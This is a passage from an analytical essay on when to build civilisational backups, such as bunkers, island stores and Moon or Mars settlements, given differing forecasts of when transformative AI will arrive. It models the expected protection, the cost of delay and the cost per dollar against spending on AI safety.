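A range is more useful than a middle date because it lets us estimate the chance that a backup will be finished before the singularity. The table assumes that work starts at the end of 2026 and goes to plan.

| Lead time | What could be ready | Chance of finishing first, on Ord's forecast | On Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | More archives on Earth and perhaps one on the Moon, filtered shelters with several years of food, reserves of fuel and parts on islands | About 90% | 50–72% |
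| 10 years | A refuge for about 150 people with its own power and food, an island nation that can replace its most important imports, a Moon base that still needs supplies | About 57% | 24% |
| 30 years | Many such refuges, and possibly a settlement on Mars that makes most of its air, water and food but not its more complex machines | About 29% | About 10% |

Ord's figures for 10 and 30 years come from a smooth curve through the few points he gives, so they could easily be off by five percentage points. The same curve gives about a one-in-five chance that AI arrives within five years, which matches what he writes. Kokotajlo's 24% is more exact, because he himself gives a 24% chance that the AI arrives after the presidential term ending in January 2037.

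Slow projects have the best odds under the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, where a backup that takes 30 years has a little more than an even chance of being ready before AGI. But on Ord's curve, a Mars city that took 62 years would have only about a 16% chance, and SpaceX would have to keep paying for it the whole time.

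## Should a backup be built now or later?

Whether to start building a backup now depends on how many dangerous years would remain after it opened, and on what else the money could fund. A backup that opened a month before transformative AI arrived would have protected people for only a month by then. Among people who have considered the problem, some want to settle space now, some want refuges on Earth that can be built quickly, some would rather fund AI safety, and some would wait until technology makes a backup easier to build.

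### The case for settling space now

Musk compares a Mars settlement to life insurance. In an interview covered in Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk* (2025), he said it would insure nobody while it still needed supply ships. Ending that dependence would take decades, which is a reason to start early. When he turned to the Moon in February 2026, he again gave time as a reason, according to Reuters: "The overriding priority is securing the future of civilization and the Moon is faster."

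SpaceX has made a similar argument to investors. According to its prospectus, people who live on only one planet face threats they can neither predict nor control. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had lost $2.6 billion from operations in 2025, on revenue of $18.7 billion, and was selling shares partly to finance its Moon and Mars projects. Outside reports put the sale at about $75 billion.

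Such threats are a good reason to have a second home eventually, but they don't show that work has to start this year. In the interview described in Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*, Musk said of the danger only that "the probability is not zero". Setting a date also requires a rough estimate of how high the probability is each year and how long it will stay there.

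Vinge wanted settlements mainly in case the singularity never came. In his 2007 talk, he still considered it the most likely future, barring a catastrophe. He thought nobody could usefully plan for life after a singularity, but that plans reaching more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal if it didn't happen.

He also imagined how the singularity might fail to happen. Programmers never work out how to write the software for a superhuman mind, large automation projects collapse, and customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use well. By 2040, in what he called the Age of Failed Dreams, elderly enthusiasts are still asking where the singularity is. Nuclear arsenals still exist, and he considered a return to a Cold War standoff a very plausible way for civilisation to end. The software failure he described now looks much less likely, but progress in AI could still stall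 for other reasons.

If humanity did survive, Vinge thought repeated collapses and recoveries were more plausible than a long golden age. Nobody knows how deep the collapses would be or how long the recoveries would take, because there is only one human history to learn from. Vinge hoped that many separate settlements, eventually around other stars, could compare their histories by radio and learn which habits destroy a civilisation. Doctors learned about heart disease in a similar way, by following thousands of people in Framingham, Massachusetts, for decades.

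Vinge urged his audience to reject any big programme of human spaceflight that didn't first aim for much cheaper launches. Governments could help by offering prizes, or by promising to buy launches for a fixed tonnage each year from any company that met a target price. He didn't offer space as a way to avoid the singularity.

### Refuges on Earth, AI safety or patience

Supporters of refuges on Earth point out that people already know how to build most of what a refuge needs, and that nuclear war and pandemics are already dangers. Baum and colleagues also propose refuges in space, and suggest offsetting their high cost by adding them to missions with scientific, political or commercial goals. A refuge on a commercial Moon base might cost only as much as the extra equipment, but the owners would choose the base's site and design for other reasons.

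Many people who worry about AI would rather spend the money on making AI safe. Safety work seems to accomplish more than any shelter if AI is the largest danger, a hostile AI would defeat most backups, and an aligned AI would help with the remaining dangers. For years, some of them have accepted shelters on Earth but argued against space colonies. They say that by the time a colony could restart civilisation without help, most of the risk from causes other than AI would have passed, and people could have improved shelters on Earth faster and more cheaply.

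Colonies have a political advantage over shelters. A shelter programme would never have places for everyone, so it would raise the question of who gets in. People support space programmes for many reasons, including curiosity and national pride, and few expect to go themselves.

*An informal review of space exploration* argues that natural dangers such as asteroids are so rare, or so far off, that humanity could forget about space for 200 years and then settle other worlds much more easily, with AGI, fusion power and robots that copy themselves. Early colonies would therefore be unnecessary if AI is aligned. The review also argues that they would be useless against a dominant misaligned AI, because probably no one could protect colonies in the solar system from it.

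On Ord's estimate that natural risks amount to 0.01% a century, waiting 200 years adds a risk of only 0.02%. But if weapons and pathogens pose a risk of 0.05% a year, the same wait adds almost 10%. The argument for waiting therefore holds only if AI arrives in much less than 200 years, or if there is a separate plan for man-made dangers.

### How much protection comes before the arrival

A simple model makes it possible to compare these answers. Let *T* be the number of years until transformative AI arrives and *L* the lead time. If *T* is longer than *L*, the backup works for *T* − *L* years before the arrival. Otherwise it gives no protection in that period. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would permanently end civilisation without a backup but that a backup could survive, and *s* the chance that the backup then does its job. For small risks,

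protection before arrival = *s* × *h* × E[max(0, *T* − *L*)]

where E means the average over the possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 8, 15 or 40 years, *h* is 0.05% a year, and *s* is one half. These figures are invented, but the spread of dates roughly reflects how much forecasters disagree.

| Lead time | Years of protection if AI arrives in 3, 8, 15 or 40 years | Average | Reduction in total risk |
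|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2, 7, 14, 39 | 15.5 years | 0.39 percentage points |
| 5 years | 0, 3, 10, 35 | 12 years | 0.30 percentage points |
| 30 years | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 years | 0.06 percentage points |

A reduction of 0.30 percentage points means that the backup would save civilisation in 3 of every 1,000 possible futures. The 40-year case accounts for 63% of the protection from the one-year backup, 73% from the five-year backup and all of it from the thirty-year backup. Without that case, and with equal chances for the other three, the reduction would be 0.19 points for the one-year backup, 0.11 for the five-year backup and zero for the thirty-year backup.

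This result fits Vinge's reasoning well. A slow space settlement makes sense as a precaution in case the singularity comes late or never, but someone confident that it will come within fifteen years has no use for one as protection beforehand.

It also quantifies the argument that a colony would be finished too late. A backup that opened today would operate for an average of 16.5 years before the arrival, while one that took thirty years to build would operate for 2.5. About 85% of the danger before the arrival would therefore have passed before the colony was ready. If a Mars city took 62 years, as SpaceX's record so far suggests, it would not be finished before the arrival even in the 40-year case.

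Musk's reason for choosing the Moon is sound in this respect. A settlement that could survive without Earth in ten years would give 0.22 points of protection, three and a half times as much as one that took thirty. But a base that imports nitrogen and carbon wouldn't give this protection, because it couldn't survive without Earth.

### What a five-year delay costs

The loss from delaying the backup by one year is *s* × *h* × the chance that AI arrives after the backup would have opened. If AI arrives before then, waiting makes no difference.

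A five-year delay reduces the protection from the one-year and five-year backups by 27% each, and from the thirty-year backup by 50%. In percentage points, the losses are 0.11, 0.08 and 0.03, so the delay reduces protection most for the quickest project. The thirty-year backup loses the largest share but the fewest percentage points because it offered little protection to begin with.

All these figures are proportional to *h*, which is very uncertain. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about 0.09% a year, so an *h* of 0.05% would mean a backup could make the difference in more than half of those catastrophes. Beckstead thought such cases were rare.

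Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) provides a second check. Two of its contributors estimated the chance of avoiding wars, engineered pandemics and similar catastrophes over roughly the next century, assuming no AI takeover or extreme concentration of power. Their estimates were 97% and 98.5% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, and 95% and 95.5% if that takes until 2045. The extra 18 years therefore add two or three percentage points of risk, or 0.11–0.17% a year. The contributors called some of these numbers guesses and included disasters that people survive but that make the future worse. An *h* of 0.05% is possible on these figures, though probably generous.

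### When the simple assumptions fail

The basic model leaves out several factors that could change the answer. The table below shows the reduction in total risk, in percentage points, under different assumptions, with the amount lost by a five-year delay in brackets.

| Assumption | 1-year backup | 5-year backup | 30-year backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.39 (27%) | 0.30 (27%) | 0.06 (50%) |
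| No 40-year case | 0.19 (52%) | 0.11 (62%) | 0 |
| Four times the danger in the last three years before AI | 0.59 (27%) | 0.47 (29%) | 0.12 (26%) |
| Some protection through the arrival | 1.39 (26%) | 1.05 (32%) | 0.31 (10%) |
| The same danger for 100 years, whenever AI arrives | 2.48 (5%) | 2.38 (5%) | 1.75 (7%) |

If the danger is concentrated in the last years before the singularity, as the worries about engineered pathogens and preventive war suggest, all three backups become more valuable. The slow project's value rises by the largest proportion, because in the one case where it opens in time, it is operating during the most dangerous years.

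Protection through the arrival matters even more. In the earlier example of AI disasters that leave no active AI, a refuge reduced the risk from AI from 10% to 9%. If the refuge must open before the arrival to do this, its benefit is one percentage point multiplied by the chance that it opens in time. That adds 1 point for the one-year backup, 0.75 for the five-year one and 0.25 for the thirty-year one, in each case more than all the protection before the arrival. If only one AI catastrophe in fifty left no active AI, instead of one in five, the addition would still be up to 0.1 points.

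If the danger continues for a century, a backup is worth much more, but delaying it loses only a small share of that value. The thirty-year project then looks worthwhile, because it would still provide 70 years of protection. The argument that a colony would come too late therefore fails if the arrival of AI doesn't end the other risks.

A dangerous aftermath is still only a weak reason to start today if an aligned AI could build an equally good refuge within a year. Starting early would then protect people for only one extra year after the arrival, which adds about 0.025 points. The gain would be much larger if nobody could build a refuge later, for example because the companies that owned the AI had no interest in refuges, or because a government used AI to forbid them.

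The basic figures already reflect both halves of the argument for waiting, since they include no benefit from a backup during or after the arrival. Even so, the five-year backup is worth 0.30 points. Anyone who wants to wait must therefore also show that the dangers before the arrival are small, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

#### Falling costs

Waiting may also make a backup cheaper. A five-year delay that loses 27% of the protection breaks even, per dollar, if the cost falls by 27% in that time, or about 6% a year. The same delay loses half the protection of the thirty-year project, so its cost would have to fall by about 13% a year. The tenfold fall in launch costs that Vinge wanted would amount to 11% a year if it took twenty years, which is slightly too slow for the thirty-year project to break even.

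Waiting is more attractive if the money is invested in the meantime. With a return of 3% a year after inflation, the cost of a quick refuge would have to fall by only a little over 3% a year to justify waiting. Construction on Earth doesn't reliably get cheaper that fast, though robots could change this.

A shorter lead time may matter more than a lower price. If five years of progress in rocketry shortened a Mars project from thirty years to twenty-five, people who waited for it would finish on the same date as people who started now and would spend less. But if that progress comes mainly from working on the settlement, most of it won't happen while everyone waits.

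### What a bunker costs and what else the money could do

An early published estimate for a bunker of the kind effective altruists discussed was $100 million to $300 million. A later estimate, based on the actual costs of comparable projects, was $200 million to $20 billion, including about twenty years of operation. Large construction projects often exceed their budgets, so the wider range is more believable.

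The immediate benefit is small. If the bunker costs $400 million, holds 150 people and takes five years to build, then in the basic model it has a 0.3% chance of saving them before AI arrives. That is an average of 0.45 lives saved, at nearly $900 million each. Beckstead therefore calls the cost per life saved unimpressive, but says the cost per future generation could conceivably be impressive.

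The case for a bunker depends mostly on the benefit to people who don't exist yet, and on whether the risk later falls far enough for many generations to follow. A government could still justify the expense if its citizens were willing to pay a little for this purpose. Split among 330 million Americans, $400 million is about $1.20 each.

A published cost-effectiveness calculation uses the same $400 million cost but much lower risks. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01% by 2100, which comes to about 0.0027% for 2031 to 2050. If a bunker halved that, it would reduce extinction risk by 0.0034 percentage points per billion dollars. The basic model gives 0.75 points per billion, more than 200 times as much, almost entirely because its yearly hazard is much higher. The person who made the calculation thought even the lower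 figure was far too optimistic.

Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of AI safety work reduces the risk from AI. If it removes one hundredth of that risk, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points on Ord's estimate of 10%. The bunker would then be 7.5 times better value than safety work if the basic model's hazard is right, but about 30 times worse if the superforecasters' is.

This second comparison combines a pessimistic view of AI with an optimistic view of biology. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. One hundredth of that is 0.0038 percentage points, almost the same as the bunker's 0.0034. Someone who uses the superforecasters' estimates for both risks would therefore see little difference between safety work and the bunker. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and engineered pathogens are not should clearly prefer safety work.

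The closest published comparison is *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022). It compared spending on AGI safety with spending on foods that people could still produce after a nuclear winter or an abrupt change of climate. It used Monte Carlo models, which repeatedly draw each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range. The foods were usually more cost-effective.

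Denkenberger helped found an organisation that promotes such foods, and the models include guesses about whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. The models also predate the recent acceleration in AI, which has changed how urgent safety research is and how much money is available for it. Still, the comparison shows that AI safety doesn't automatically take priority, even for people who care mainly about the distant future. It also supports protecting food for millions of people before building shelters for a few hundred.

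#### Do backups and AI safety compete?

Preventing a catastrophe and building a refuge may not draw on the same resources. Forethought expects that if AI arrives soon, safety research will be short of skilled people more than money, because new projects couldn't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time. A refuge needs engineers, farmers and nurses, few of whom would otherwise work on AI. Prevention and refuges compete more for pandemic specialists and ministers' attention, and the conflict would be greatest if a government treated its new bunker as a reason to put less effort into prevention.

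A backup could also help AI safety by making it less dangerous to wait. In the earlier launch-date example, with a background hazard of 0.2% a year, the best wait was about 16 years and the total risk was 5.1%. Suppose that catastrophes a backup could survive made up 0.05 percentage points of that hazard, and that a backup already existed and worked half the time. The hazard would fall to 0.175% a year, the best wait would lengthen by a little over a year, and the total risk would fall to 4.7%. The gain is modest, but it would help people who want more time for safety research.

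People who buy SpaceX shares hope to profit from satellites and launches, and wouldn't otherwise give the money to a safety institute. The Moon and Mars projects therefore divert less money from prevention than their price suggests. The trade-off is much more direct for a charity or government choosing between a refuge and a laboratory that monitors new diseases.

### Long projects and short timelines

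In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord makes the best case for slow projects. He argues that planners should prepare for both an early and a late arrival because forecasts differ so much. He adds that they can't wait until the date becomes clear, because by then only the crudest responses will be possible.

He uses the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from the first plan to a real effect on the world. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. People who work on the transition to advanced AI are probably neglecting such projects.

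The discount is larger for a backup than for a book, because a book may do most of its good once it is published, while a backup protects people year by year. In the basic model, a thirty-year project has a 25% chance of opening before AI arrives but gives only 15% of the protection of a backup that opened immediately. For a five-year project, the two figures are close, at 75% and 73%.

Ord's favourite long projects also grow over time. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give more to charity, now has more than 10,000 members. A Mars settlement might grow too, but even with 10,000 residents it would not work as a backup if it still needed supply ships from Earth. A profession of refuge builders is a closer comparison, because its members could train others and add a new site every few years.

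If the singularity arrives late, a backup will also have to suit a different world. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead in AI, China may have invaded Taiwan and the public may feel very differently about AI. A refuge that depends on one president or one billionaire for funding is a poor long-term project, even if the building could last for centuries.

#### Which arrival dates offer the most leverage?

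People who expect AI soon often argue for planning mainly for an early arrival, because fewer people are prepared for it and the danger of takeover is greater. Forethought tested this by comparing how much a given effort could achieve if AI research became fully automatic by 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. It found that the effort would not generally achieve more in the earliest case.

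Work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. Within that range, people who can already do the work have more influence if AI arrives early, and people with money have more if it arrives later, because organisations need time to grow. Efforts to improve a future without takeover probably have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

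Forethought estimates that if humanity avoided a takeover, the future would be 30–50% better with an arrival in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that the future would be 55–90% better with an arrival in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because China would have more influence by 2045, and Forethought expects power to be more concentrated under Chinese dominance. The contributors say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

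A backup, by contrast, adds more protection the later AI arrives, because it protects people for longer. A backup that takes five years to build adds nothing if AI arrives in 3 years, 0.08 points if it arrives in 8, 0.25 in 15 and 0.88 in 40. The 40-year case would still contribute the most even if survival in it were worth only half as much as in the 15-year case. So someone who works on AI safety in case AI arrives early could also support a backup as a hedge against a late arrival.

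The opposite is true for people who care mainly about disasters during the arrival of the singularity. For them, a refuge only has to open in time, and extra years of service add little. Shelters that can be built quickly are useful early and remain useful if AI arrives late, whereas a half-built Mars city is useless if AI arrives early.

### What is best done first

The choice between now and later also differs from one part of a project to another. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asked which kinds of work to reduce existential risk are more valuable early and which late.

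His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. Distant threats are hard to see clearly, so someone who works on them now may choose the wrong threat or the wrong way to deal with it. Better tools may also appear, or others may do the job anyway. For these reasons, he thought specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

Other work benefits from an early start. Changing direction is easier before people have committed themselves, and skills last longer if people acquire them sooner. Money and supporters can attract more of both. Ord thought it plausible that early work of this sort could be ten times as valuable as the same work done later. Some tasks also have what he calls serial depth, meaning that their stages must be done in order. Builders can't start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they finish the ninth,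 however many builders there are.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that it mattered over only a couple of years. It probably matters more for refuges than for research, because a team has to choose a site before installing a reactor, and install the reactor before testing whether people can live there. More money would not shorten a two-year test with the doors closed.

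Nearsightedness is less of a problem for refuges than Ord's reasoning about research might suggest. Food, clean air and trained people would be useful in almost any disaster that a refuge could survive, whereas a vaccine against one imagined pathogen may never be needed. Nearsightedness is a much bigger problem for space settlements, because a design from 2026 could be obsolete long before anyone moves in.

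The time available has also shrunk since Ord wrote in 2014. A survey of experts then gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, about 26 years away, and he recommended a decade of preparation before more direct work. That decade has passed. His own median date for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away, so much of the work that could wait in 2014 is now due.

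One reader of the essay objected that a movement may dissolve, or its members lose interest, before the right moment comes. The refuge project that lost momentum after FTX collapsed in 2022 shows that money can disappear too. The reader also argued that practical work attracts people and teaches them things they can't learn from planning. Ord accepted part of this, since he too wanted some early research to find out which risks are credible.

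For an expensive refuge, this suggests spending a little now and deciding on construction later. Suppose that $20 million for a design, a site and a small trained team shortened the remaining work from five years to three. If construction then started in five years, the refuge would give 0.24 points of protection. Without the preparation, the same delay would reduce protection to 0.22 points, from 0.30 if construction started now. The preparation would therefore recover almost a third of the protection lost to the delay, for 5% of the refuge's price. It would also leave time to learn whether the design works before anyone paid for the rest.

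This caution doesn't apply to cheap backups. A store of seeds, fuel or machine parts on a well-placed island takes about a year to prepare. Delaying it would lose more protection than delaying other backups, and it costs too little for a later design to save much money.

For space, the most useful early work is tests that could show a settlement won't work, such as the proposed trial on Devon Island. Biologists could also raise several generations of mice in a rotating spacecraft that imitates Martian gravity. If either test failed, planners would find out many years before the first settlers set out, and before spending perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.
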